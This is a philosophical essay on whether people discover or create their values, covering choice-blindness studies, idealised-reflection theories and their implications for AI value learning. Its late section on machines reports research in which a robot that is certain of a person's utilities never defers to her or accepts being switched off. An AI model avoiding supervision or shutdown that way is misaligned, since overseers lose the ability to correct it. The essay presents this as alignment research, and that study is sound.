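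These experiments come closest to supporting the view that people make some of their values by choosing. Preferences change most after choices between options that people rate about equally, which is roughly where Chang thinks commitment matters. Part of this pattern, though, is the statistical effect that Chen and Risen identified. The holiday experiment suggests that someone who merely picks a tin from a shelf may like it slightly more afterwards. But the participants didn't will their preferences to change, and they probably didn't notice the change. Liking a poster slightly more is also much less than caring about it. Frankfurt can accept these results and still deny that a father could come to love a different child by choosing to. A realist may prefer Lee and Pezzulo's explanation, since on their account the woman choosing a snack noticed something good about the orange that she had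 overlooked.

### Defending an opinion one did not give

In the free-choice experiments, people at least remember what they chose. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would notice if someone reversed their moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as that governments should not be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

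Participants then turned back to the first page and explained some of their answers aloud. By then, a strip of paper with some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing statements with the opposite meaning underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should.

Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, mostly by saying they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal. Independent raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53 per cent had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their answer had been extreme, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals at the very ends of the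 scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice. The researchers explained the trick at the end of the session, so the study doesn't show whether any of the new opinions would have lasted.

This implies that people often don't find out what they think by looking inward. If the participants had consulted a settled opinion about surveillance, the reversed answer should have seemed wrong to them. Instead, many of them apparently took the marks on the page as evidence of what they thought and found reasons to match. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests a similar explanation for results in the United States, where participants corrected only 12 per cent of false answers when a magic trick was used to change them on paper, but 41 per cent when they were changed on a computer. People know that computers malfunction, but they don't expect a paper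 questionnaire to change, so they assume the answers on it are theirs.

This doesn't mean that people choose their opinions, since the participants were defending answers they had not chosen. Sartre might have compared them to the Jesuit who took his failures as a sign of what God wanted, because they inferred their beliefs from marks on a page.

Some participants may also have noticed the reversals and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this in 2025 with 64 people who chose between pairs of photographs or faces. In eight of the thirty trials, a computer showed them the picture they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Their pupils widened more in these trials, as pupils often do when people are surprised, whether or not they said anything. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice the swap but don't report it. But some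 of their comparisons involved very few people, and a widening pupil doesn't show that someone knows what is wrong.

Politeness is also a less convincing explanation for the moral survey. It might explain why someone let a wrong answer pass, but not so easily why she went on to argue for it. Hall and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether anything had seemed odd, and very few said they had noticed a reversal without mentioning it. The researchers point out that people who didn't want to admit being fooled had a reason to say they had noticed.

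A better reply for Frankfurt is that people can improvise reasons without changing what they care about. Many people have an opinion about email surveillance but would not be troubled if the law went the other way. Hall and colleagues' results give this some support. Politically active people noticed reversals more often when discussing current issues than when discussing general principles, perhaps because they had already argued about those issues or campaigned on them. But other participants gave extreme answers about war and immigration and then defended the opposite, and it would be surprising if none of them cared about these issues.

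An experiment on political opinions gives Frankfurt more support. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) reversed people's answers to political statements in Argentina. Participants were less confident about the altered answers even when they didn't notice the reversal. Their voting intentions didn't change, although earlier researchers had found such changes in Sweden.

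None of the people in Hall and colleagues' study had to give up anything for the opinions they defended. The man who thought he loved scholarship learned he was wrong only when he could have it without the prestige. A better test of whether someone's values had changed would be to offer her a similar choice months later, when she had forgotten the questionnaire.

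## Whether ideal reflection finds a person's values or makes them

Someone who defends an opinion about surveillance that she never gave may still have a real opinion on the subject, perhaps the one she would reach if she had a month to think and knew how the police use such powers. Many philosophers who reject normative realism apply this idea to values in general. They deny that anything is valuable independently of people's attitudes, but they think a person can be wrong about what is valuable for her, because her present attitudes may differ from the ones she would have after ideal reflection.

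The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this view, which he calls idealising subjectivism, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). On his definition, a thing is valuable in itself, relative to a person, if and only if she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealising procedure, and it is valuable because she would have them. The attitudes may be desires, cares, judgements or commitments. The procedure might give her full information, a more vivid imagination or more coherent views.

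A realist and an idealising subjectivist can agree that a fully informed person would value friendship. The realist thinks she would value it because it is valuable, whereas the idealising subjectivist thinks it is valuable for her because she would value it.

### Mistakes without independent values

Idealising subjectivism had been roughly Carlsmith's best guess, and he gives several cases that make it attractive. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot without consciousness. Betty is passionate about a cause, but she would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress her friend. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows the same money would save several lives on average if he gave it to a malaria charity, and he would give it away if he imagined those lives vividly.

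All three seem to be making mistakes, and idealising subjectivists can say so without claiming that anything is valuable independently of people's attitudes. But only Alfred is simply wrong about how to get what he wants, because a walk in the park can't make a robot happy. Betty's case is less clear, since people sometimes take up a cause to impress a friend and later care about it for its own sake. We can call her enthusiasm a mistake only if we assume that her reaction to learning where it came from counts for more than the enthusiasm itself.

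Idealising subjectivism also has strange consequences. If a man would still want to eat bricks after ideal reflection, eating bricks would be valuable for him. Carlsmith accepts that some cases like this are possible, but he is more interested in how an idealising subjectivist can say which reflection procedure is ideal.

### No goal to read off

Carlsmith starts with Clippy, an imaginary robot that makes as many paperclips as it can. Suppose its programmers wrote this goal into one part of the machine. They could give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence and check that the goal stayed the same. But they wouldn't need to idealise Clippy in this way to learn its goal, because they could read what they had written.

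Carlsmith assumes that human beings have no such written-in goal. They have a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits of thought, which the idealising procedure has to turn into a coherent set of values. On this view, a person's values are whatever the procedure produces, so we can't require it to leave them unchanged. We also can't choose the most accurate procedure, because there is no right answer apart from the procedure.

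Frankfurt would question this assumption. A father who loves his daughter wholeheartedly has something close to a built-in goal, and he could reject any procedure that would leave him indifferent to her. But Frankfurt has less to tell people whose love is divided, and they have the most reason to wonder what a wiser version of themselves would want.

Some procedures are obviously not ideal. If a blow to the head made someone want to eat bricks, nobody would conclude that he had discovered his values. Carlsmith gives a harder case. He imagines a version of himself with full information, which is more than a human brain could hold, so he gives this version a brain the size of a galaxy and calls it galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces in intricate patterns between tiny mirrored machines. The machines are computing something Carlsmith has no concept for, which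 galaxy Joe describes as a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious.

Carlsmith could create this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies, but galaxy Joe says choosing them would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may understand something precious that Carlsmith can't, or he may have changed so much that his wishes have no more authority over Carlsmith than Clippy's goal does.

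The same problem comes up with ordinary human minds. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. He now thinks reading it would brainwash him, but if he read it, he would think it had shown him a better way to live. He knows how he would react, but he can't determine from that whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel.

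One possible test is whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any message. If an orator could convince people of anything, we should be suspicious of the values they learn from him. But people also become attached to whichever family and home town they grow up with, and few would give up those attachments because they could have formed different ones. The test also doesn't rule out the novel, which persuades through its content. Asking whether the altruist would keep his new values while remembering how he got them doesn't help much either, because once he had become an egoist he would probably recommend the book.

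### Three ways to choose the procedure

If we try to choose an ideal procedure without relying on the person's own attitudes, Carlsmith thinks full information is the best candidate. Someone who knows everything has no reason to put off a decision in case she learns something new. But it isn't clear that a fully informed being would speak for the original person. If a dog were given full information, few owners would let the resulting galaxy-sized mind decide whether to put the dog down. Carlsmith finds it hard to say why human beings should be different.

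The order in which someone learns the same information may also affect what she ends up valuing, a problem known as path-dependence. Someone who reads the egoist novel first might be unmoved by later accounts of poverty, while someone who reads those accounts first might find the novel shallow.

Facts alone may also fail to resolve conflicts between a person's convictions. In another of Carlsmith's cases, Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit. He thinks it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would give up this last belief. Someone else might decide instead that buying the suit is wrong, and the two could go on disagreeing however many facts they learned.

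Philosophers often require more of the idealised person than full information. They may also require her to be calm and empathetic, or to have reached reflective equilibrium, a stable balance between her general principles and her intuitions about particular cases. These additions bring in value judgements. It isn't obvious that people judge better when calm than when angry, since anger sometimes helps them take an injustice seriously. It is also unclear how much a person should care about having simple principles. Scientists may prefer simple theories because the truth is often simple, but an idealising subjectivist can't give that reason, because he doesn't believe in an independent truth about value.

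Even giving someone unlimited time to think may affect her conclusions. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that if the world stood still while she reflected, there would be nobody for her to rescue. Many people devote themselves to helping others because they feel the need is urgent. Without that feeling, she might come to care more about planning a good future than about relieving suffering.

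We could instead let the person's actual attitudes determine the procedure. If she trusts her calm judgements more than her angry ones, her calm judgements count. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition is similar, since it refers partly to the people we wish we were. But someone who is unsure what to value may be just as unsure how to reflect. Carlsmith compares her to a group that can't agree on how to vote and tries to settle the matter by voting in the best way. Her view of how to reflect might also depend on the weather or what she had for breakfast.

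This approach also gives a person's attitudes about reflection a special authority. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most of us would side with the wish, but both are desires, and we need some reason to give one priority over the other. Frankfurt faced the same problem when he relied on second-order desires. And if a person's present view of reflection settles which procedure is ideal, she can't be wrong about the procedure. Yet people doubt their methods when they dislike the results. A woman who found that her favourite way of reasoning would lead her to stop caring about her friends might well give up that way of reasoning.

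Asking which procedure the person would choose if she were idealised is circular, because we would first need to know how to idealise her. We could instead require only that someone who had gone through a procedure would endorse it. Carlsmith thinks this test is far too easy to pass. If someone brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips, he would be glad of the brainwashing, because it had led him to make more paperclips. A manager who set out to be candid and became a bully might likewise endorse the process that changed him.

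Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ten copies of Carlsmith think for a thousand years, and another ten copies spend a thousand years checking each step. He could always ask for a hundred copies, or for someone to check the checkers. In practice, people stop when they run out of time or money, but on this view the ideal procedure determines what is valuable, so any stopping point needs a justification.

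### Agreement, vagueness and small steps

An idealising subjectivist can hope that the choice of procedure makes little difference to the result. Perhaps a person would end up with much the same values whatever order she read her books in, provided she avoided obvious mistakes. Carlsmith allows that this might be true. Nobody can test it directly, because the procedures require far more time and intelligence than anyone has.

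Some people might argue that it is rational to act as though reflection will converge. If it does, they gain by following it, and if it doesn't, no outcome is better than any other, so they lose nothing. A commenter on the essay objects that this is true only of people who don't yet know what they value. The altruist who refuses to read the novel already has something to lose, because he might give up helping people for a conclusion he would never have reached by reading something else.

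Another reply is to accept that a person's values are partly indeterminate. Some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have. In the same way, if almost every idealised version of a man would think that torturing cats is worthless, he makes a mistake by devoting his life to it, even if those versions disagree about much else. This is probably the best reply to Carlsmith, because it allows for real mistakes without assuming that there is a single ideal self. But it offers little help to someone torn between two worthwhile ideals, since her idealised selves may disagree about which to favour.

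The AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Carlsmith that idealisation doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but thinks it is a useful guide. He suggests idealising in small steps, so that each version of a person approves the next. Someone exhausted and short of money could first imagine herself rested and secure, and let that version decide how to continue. Small steps avoid the leap to galaxy Joe, but they can still add up to a large change. A manager might become slightly harsher each month and approve of every change. Christiano thinks the method loses much of its value once it has dealt with the most obvious problems. He also thinks that even the early steps involve value judgements, because they can strengthen some of a person's conflicting desires at the expense of others.

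Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on the foundations of ethics, asks whether idealising subjectivism might be only a temporary position. People confused about mathematics might have said they should believe whatever an idealised version of themselves would believe. That would have been a sensible policy until they understood mathematics better, but a poor account of what makes a theorem true. On this reading, people might eventually discover through reflection that realism is correct, in which case reflection would be a way of finding values that don't depend on it.

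Carlsmith replies that he once thought something similar, because reflecting seemed the best thing to do whichever theory of value was true. He now doubts that "reflect ideally" is a clear enough instruction to follow in the meantime. He also thinks realists can't explain why our beliefs about value would match independent facts. Dai considers this weak evidence against realism, because there may be an explanation that humans aren't yet clever enough to find. Even if Dai is right, someone deciding whether to read the egoist novel still has to choose a way of reflecting now.

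### Whether reasons require an idealised self

If choosing a procedure is so hard, a subjectivist might try to do without one. In *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, Reitsma (2026) recommends this in a critique of the philosopher Marko Jurjako. Jurjako holds that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she would be disposed to do it on the basis of that fact if she were rational. He relies on Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that his glass contains petrol. Jurjako thinks the man has no reason to drink, because he wouldn't want to if he knew what was in the glass.

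Reitsma thinks the man's actual desire is enough to explain this. The man wants gin, and drinking petrol won't get him any, so drinking it isn't advisable. He may still have reasoned perfectly well, since waiters hardly ever serve petrol. Reitsma argues that Jurjako confuses whether an action is advisable with how well the person reasons about it. Better information helps people find out what is advisable but doesn't make it advisable.

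Reitsma adds that idealising someone can change their desires in irrelevant ways. He quotes Donald Hubin's example of a man whose vivid awareness of some facts about number theory happens to make him want to put pebbles in his navel. The drinker might likewise become so alarmed at the thought of dishonest waiters that he never wanted to drink in a bar again. It is hard to see why this should affect what he has reason to do now, when he wants a gin and tonic.

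In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) answers that we should treat the idealised self as an adviser, not as an example to copy. In a case he borrows from Michael Smith, a man loses so badly at squash that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were calm, he would shake his opponent's hand, but if he tries that now, he may hit him. A calm adviser who knew how angry he was would tell him to leave the court. Jurjako also argues that Reitsma's talk of what is advisable already relies on an adviser of this kind.

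Reitsma seems right about the petrol, since the man's desire and the contents of the glass settle the matter without an imagined adviser. But his simpler view is less useful when a person's desires conflict. He allows that a basic desire may fail to give someone a reason, but only because of her other desires. This leaves open whether Harriet's wish to be rid of her cruelty defeats the cruelty or the other way round. Treating the idealised self as an adviser doesn't solve her problem either, because an idealised self like Galaxy Joe can give advice too, and she would still have to decide which adviser to trust.

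Jurjako also has to answer David Enoch, who asks why subjectivists should idealise at all. Realists can easily answer that well-informed people are better at finding out what is really valuable. Jurjako says that idealising lets a subjectivist distinguish the reasons people have from the reasons they seem to have. He compares this to colour, where we can say that grass is green because ordinary people see it as green in normal light, and still say that someone who sees it as another colour under a red lamp is mistaken. But people mostly agree about what counts as normal light, whereas they disagree about whether an altruist is better placed to judge his values before or after reading the novel.

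Jurjako (2026), in *Précis of the Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, defends idealisation but accepts that reflection partly makes the reasons it is supposed to find. He thinks reflection may lead people to revise even desires that once seemed basic to them, and he doubts that there must be a settled answer about their reasons before they reflect. He also leaves open whose conception of a rational person should decide such questions, and expects people to work this out partly by negotiating with each other.

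### Choices that create a standard

Carlsmith goes further and argues that a person sometimes has to create the standard she will judge herself by. He borrows Ruth Chang's contrast between a passive view of rational agency, on which people only recognise and respond to reasons, and an active view, on which they also create some of them. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang argues that the passive view rests on a mistaken assumption that the normative domain is fundamentally like the non-normative one.

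Idealising subjectivists reject the realist's independent values, but Carlsmith thinks many of them are still passive, because they treat every choice as an attempt to match a standard set by a hypothetical self. He illustrates the problem with a deliberately simple version of the view, on which a person should do whatever she would do if she had full information. Suppose she already has full information and asks what she should do. On this view, she should do whatever she would do in her current situation, but what she would do is try to do what she should. Her reasoning stays circular unless she makes a decision.

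The circle doesn't affect every version of idealising subjectivism. If the standard depended on what she would desire, for instance, a desire might arise in her without any decision. But the example shows that a person sometimes still has to decide for herself, however much information she has.

Carlsmith concludes that people can reject their idealised self even if every idealising procedure produces the same one. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith thought the friend was free to refuse to follow such a person. This seems right, but it isn't clear that the friend would be creating a new value by refusing. He would presumably refuse because he already cares about the people Voldemort would hurt, and Frankfurt could say that this care is reason enough.

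Galaxy Joe is a better example of a choice that creates a standard, because Carlsmith's present cares may not determine whether he should trust a being he can't understand. Chang would allow him to create a reason here only if his existing reasons didn't settle the matter. Carlsmith sets no such limit, and he thinks choices like this come up throughout reflection, not just at the end. His view is therefore closer to existentialism, as he says, and it faces the same dilemma as radical choice. If he trusts galaxy Joe for no reason, he seems merely to have picked. Carlsmith replies that someone choosing between the puppies and the mirrored machines cares about the outcome, unlike someone picking between identical things. He admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice can be more than arbitrary.

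He also calls these choices infallible in a sense, because they don't aim to match anything. A commenter on the essay objects that nobody would call a person's taste in food infallible, since taste can't be correct or incorrect. Carlsmith agrees that the word may mislead, but he says that if he chose the puppies, he would still hope he wasn't making a huge mistake. People rarely feel this about their tastes. But the feeling doesn't show that there was a right answer, since someone who believed that her choice created the standard could still worry that she had misunderstood the options or would regret her decision.

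Carlsmith still finds idealised selves useful as advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see what his actions do to other people. He trusts the ghost partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is, and if it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines the ghost making copies of itself, altering their minds and building a civilisation. At first he would defer to these ghosts, but as they became harder to understand, he would increasingly have to decide whether their values were worth following.

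A manager trying to give up flattery could use such an adviser in the same way. If she imagines watching a trainee rewrite a report she wrongly praised, she may find that she cares more about his work than about his liking her. But if she learns that after a thousand years of reflection she would admire a kind of candour she can't now make sense of, she has learned something about that future self, and she still has to decide whether to live by that candour.

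## What follows for machines that learn human values

Engineers who build a machine to act for someone need some way to tell it what she values. Few people could write out everything they care about, so engineers usually have the machine infer it from their choices, words or feedback, which researchers call value learning. Most methods assume that the person's values already exist for the machine to find. If people create some of their values by committing themselves, that assumption is partly false, and a machine could observe everything a person does and still infer her values incorrectly.

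### The standard set-up

In the standard setup, a person has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that she prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first has the higher number. The function stays the same while the machine learns. The machine sees her choices but not the numbers, and it looks for the numbers that best explain them. Engineers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because in ordinary reinforcement learning they supply the numbers as rewards and the machine learns how to act.

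In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues modelled the learning of human values as a two-player game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the machine both try to bring about what the person prefers, but only the person knows her utility function. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) lists three principles that Russell drew from the idea. The machine's purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them by observing human choices. Such a household robot would start out uncertain whether its owner minded noise in the morning. If she shut the kitchen door whenever it vacuumed before nine, it would gradually conclude that she minded the noise.

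Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to accept supervision. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, extend the 2016 approach with a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person who may switch it off. They prove that the robot never gains by avoiding supervision if the person chooses rationally. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot has reason to defer only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about her utility function. They ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from thirty noisy choices. A robot that used only a single best guess about her utilities never deferred.

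Developers of large language models commonly use a simpler method. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to fit a reward model that scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Another method, Constitutional AI, starts from principles written in ordinary language. *The Specification Trap* (2025) treats this as an attempt to avoid numerical weights, and connects the problem of assigning such weights with Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. But Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that written principles still conflict, and that developers settle those conflicts during training with a reward model that produces a single score.

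Reward models can rank answers wrongly even when nobody finds the choice hard. In 2024 Ge and colleagues showed that a reward model that adds up weighted features can rank the answer everyone prefers below another. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that the same can happen with some reward models that are more flexible, including neural networks with one hidden layer.

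### The choice rule

People don't always choose the same way, so the machine needs a rule that connects utilities with probabilities. The usual one dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

- P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A when she has to choose between A and B.
- U(A) and U(B) are the utilities of the two options for her.
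- exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets.
- β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the option with the higher utility. If β is 0, she picks at random, and as β grows she makes fewer and fewer slips.

With β = 1, she picks each of two equally good options half the time. She picks an option that is one point better about 73 per cent of the time, and one that is five points better about 99 per cent of the time. So under this rule, inconsistent choices are evidence that the two utilities are close.

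### Tea, coffee and better tea

Chang's example of a woman who finds coffee and tea on a par shows where this goes wrong. When she chooses between them many times, she takes tea 50 per cent of the time. She takes a more fragrant tea over the original 99 per cent of the time, but still takes it over coffee only 50 per cent of the time.

The choice rule can't reproduce this pattern. With β = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

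1. She picks tea over coffee 50 per cent of the time, so tea and coffee have the same utility.
2. She picks the fragrant tea over the original 99 per cent of the time, so its utility is higher by the natural logarithm of 0.99/0.01, which is about 4.6.
3. The fragrant tea must then also beat coffee by about 4.6, so she should pick it over coffee 99 per cent of the time.

Suppose engineers give the machine equal numbers of all three choices and have it find the utilities that make her choices most probable. If coffee's utility is 0, the best fit is a compromise that puts the original tea at about −0.74 and the fragrant tea at about 0.74.

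| Choice | What she does | What the best fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tea over coffee | 50% | 32% |
| Fragrant tea over tea | 99% | 81% |
| Fragrant tea over coffee | 50% | 68% |

All three predictions are wrong, and more data with the same percentages wouldn't improve them. Changing β wouldn't help either, because doubling β and halving every utility leaves the predictions unchanged.

She could still have fixed utilities. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person who has two utility functions, perhaps one for taste and one for how awake a drink makes her feel. She combines them to make a choice, but the weight she gives each varies a little from one occasion to the next. She reliably chooses a drink that is better in both ways, whatever the weights, but when each drink is better in one way, a small shift in the weights can reverse her choice. This would fit her behaviour fairly well. John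 Broome could also say that it is vague which drink is better. So the tea and coffee case counts against giving each drink one number and assuming that she is equally erratic about every pair, but it can't establish parity by itself.

### Letting people say that they can't decide

Machines could do better if people could say when they can't decide. Benavoli and colleagues show that a perfectly rational person who has to choose between options she finds incomparable will appear to make mistakes. A robot that is certain of her utilities would then have no reason to defer to her, because its own estimate would appear more reliable than her choices. In their model, when she can call options incomparable, deferring to her is never worse than not deferring.

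In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) measured what might be lost by forcing people to answer. They distinguish conflict from indifference. Someone who must choose whether a runaway trolley spares her mother or a thousand strangers may be unable to answer because two strong priorities conflict. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, she has no answer because neither matters to her. A forced choice gives the machine no way to distinguish the two cases.

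Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing among candidates described by five features, as in deciding who should get a kidney. When a person was undecided, she flipped a coin, went by the most important feature that favoured one candidate, or chose the candidate most like herself. The machine wrongly assumed that she was following the usual choice rule. On average, its decisions lost only 0.5 per cent of the available utility when people flipped coins, 1.1 per cent when they went by one feature, and 2.6 per cent when they favoured candidates like themselves. In the worst cases, the losses were 21, 17 and 39 per cent. So a machine could look well aligned in ordinary testing and still fail someone badly in an unusual case. Flanigan and Si also found that the machine could learn from considerably fewer questions if people could report indecision.

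Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, offer a rule with four possible answers, which are that the first option is better, that the second is better, that they are equal, and that they are incomparable. Each option has a separate utility for each objective. With two objectives, their rule gives each answer a score:

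- "First is better" scores half the sum of the first option's leads on the two objectives, counting a deficit as a negative lead.
- "Second is better" scores the same amount with the sign reversed.
- "Equal" scores a constant, here 1.
- "Incomparable" scores the gap between the two leads, divided by the square root of 2 (leaving out two adjustable constants).

The probability of an answer is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity for all four answers. Suppose route A for a driverless car is 10 points better than route B on speed and 10 points worse on safety. "Incomparable" scores about 14.1 and no other answer scores more than 1, so "incomparable" is almost certain. Now suppose an improved route A is 6 points better than the original on both objectives. The rule gives a 99 per cent probability that a person will prefer it to the original. Compared with B,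 the improved route is 16 points better on speed and 4 points worse on safety. "Incomparable" still scores 14.1, against 6 for "first is better", so it remains almost certain. The rule therefore predicts that a person will prefer the improved route to the original but find both incomparable with B, a pattern the usual rule could not reproduce.

This approach requires engineers to know in advance how many objectives a person has. Drago and colleagues also prove that no rule meeting their basic requirements has a convex error function, so a setting that small changes can't improve isn't guaranteed to be the best one overall. Each option now has several utilities, but they still don't change.

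Some priorities don't show up in comparisons between two options. A woman may want a hospital's rule for allocating kidneys not to disadvantage one group of patients. Her choice between two patients then depends on whom the rule favours in all the other cases, so she can't express this priority by comparing the two. Flanigan and Si show that a machine that learns only from such comparisons can miss priorities like this completely. They suggest asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret the comparisons.

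### A person who commits herself

Commitment is a problem for any method that assumes fixed utilities, even one that allows for parity. Suppose the woman chooses between tea and coffee ten times and takes each five times. She then commits herself to tea, to keep up a family custom, and takes it the next ten times. The machine pools all twenty choices, fifteen of which were tea, and predicts that she will take tea 75 per cent of the time. That figure matches neither her earlier choices, when she took tea half the time, nor her present ones, when she always takes it.

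Engineers could have the machine give more weight to recent choices, and it would soon predict correctly that she'll take tea, but without identifying the reason. She may have committed herself, or discovered that she had preferred tea all along. Her doctor may have told her to avoid coffee. These explanations lead to different predictions, since she would probably go back to coffee if the doctor withdrew the advice. Wang makes a similar point about someone who goes to Lisbon on holiday instead of Barcelona. The traveller may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it.

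Goodman concludes that learning from observed choices can't succeed in general, because people sometimes generate their own reasons, which don't show in what they do. He adds that people often form their preferences while choosing. The free-choice experiments give this some support, although the changes they found were small. But his conclusion applies mainly to machines that only watch. The woman could tell the machine about the family custom, or it could ask her. Her answer might be wrong, as people's explanations of their own opinions often are, but it would help the machine distinguish a commitment from medical advice.

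### Reward as evidence about oneself

The shift from coffee to tea looks different if people discover their values. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, argued in 2024 that people don't fully know their own values and learn about them partly from reward, the brain's signal that something is going well or badly. On this account, reward is evidence about a person's values, not the values themselves. A man who expects to love sailing but is miserable on every trip has evidence that he doesn't value it. If he then learns that a new medicine was making him miserable, he can discount that evidence, as he would a reading from a broken thermometer.

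If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a person and a machine that serves her are both trying to learn what she values. Her first ten choices between tea and coffee may have been evenly split because she hadn't yet worked out which she valued more. A machine that treated those choices as final would be making a mistake she had since corrected. This account fits some cases well, such as that of the man who wrongly thought he loved scholarship. It is less clear what the reward is evidence of when the person is changing. Katsafanas hated running, kept at it and came to love it. His eventual pleasure in it shows that he valued running by then, but hardly that he had valued it when he hated it.

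In a later post, Wentworth described a person's values as roughly whatever she feels a pleasant pull or yearning towards when she imagines it. He contrasted this with goodness, by which he meant roughly what other people tell her to value. Several readers replied that he was describing desires. One gave the example of a heroin addict for whom nothing is as appealing as heroin. On Wentworth's description, heroin would be one of the addict's values. Another reader said that a relationship feels more exciting when it is new than ten years later, when it may matter far more. A third thought that a person's values show only when she has to give up one attractive thing for another.

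Wentworth's description allows people to acquire values from others. If a girl comes to find a fashionable style appealing in itself, the style is one of her values, but if she only worries about fitting in, she values being liked. Still, the critics seem right about what the word "value" means. On Scheffler's account, valuing something also involves believing that it is worthwhile and treating it as a source of reasons, and someone can do both before she feels drawn to it. The manager who gave up flattery felt rude on her first morning of candour, so a machine that learned her values from such feelings might have drafted compliments to help her. This objection doesn't refute Wentworth and Lorell's earlier claim, because a person's feelings can be evidence about her values even if they are only part of valuing.

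Looking for one's values can also change them. In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt describes someone who decides that God gave him a voice so that he could sing. He has always had the voice, but he comes to value singing only when he interprets his voice this way. Charles Taylor made a similar point about a man who learned to describe his overeating in terms of cholesterol instead of dignity.

### Inferring one value from another

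There is a stronger case for discovery when people value one thing for the sake of another. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the fact that people never get to show their attitudes to most things. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He is still confident that a cousin of the French president, whom he has never met, would hate it too. He infers this by assuming that the cousin values health and that a scorpion would threaten it.

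His main example is Miriam, who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine will help. The vaccine's value to her depends on how much difference she expects it to make. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine will cut her chance of catching flu from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so the vaccine is worth 6 to her. A machine that knew her attitude to flu and her beliefs about the vaccine could infer the vaccine's value to her without seeing her get vaccinated. It could also infer from seeing her get vaccinated that she wants to avoid flu.

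De Font-Reaulx argues that a plain utility function leaves out which things a person wants for the sake of other things. It can record that Miriam likes being vaccinated and likes being free of flu, but not that she wants to be vaccinated in order to avoid flu. A machine that recorded only how much she likes each might keep arranging vaccinations for her after she had become immune.

His argument is about how values connect, and he says that readers may replace "value" with "desire" or "preference" throughout. The argument works best for things people want as a means to something else, such as vaccines. It helps a machine much less in predicting whether someone will put family before work, if both matter to her for their own sake and her reasons leave the choice open. Still, it gives engineers good grounds for optimism about a large class of values. For example, a machine could infer that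 someone wouldn't want a scorpion in her bedroom even if she had never committed herself on the question.

### Handing hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will make many decisions for people and asks how to make them safe. She proposes that a machine should recognise when two options are on a par, so that inference can't settle the choice, and hand the choice to a human being. She thinks that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, it is always permissible to flip a coin when they are incomparable or when nobody knows which is better, but never when they are on a par.

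In hiring, for example, a machine might find two candidates on a par because one works faster and the other is better at solving problems. It would alert the hiring committee, whose members would then decide what they wanted to stand for. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, in *The Parity Model*, their answer would help shape the algorithm as well as settle that choice. If they committed themselves to problem-solving, the machine would therefore compare later candidates differently.

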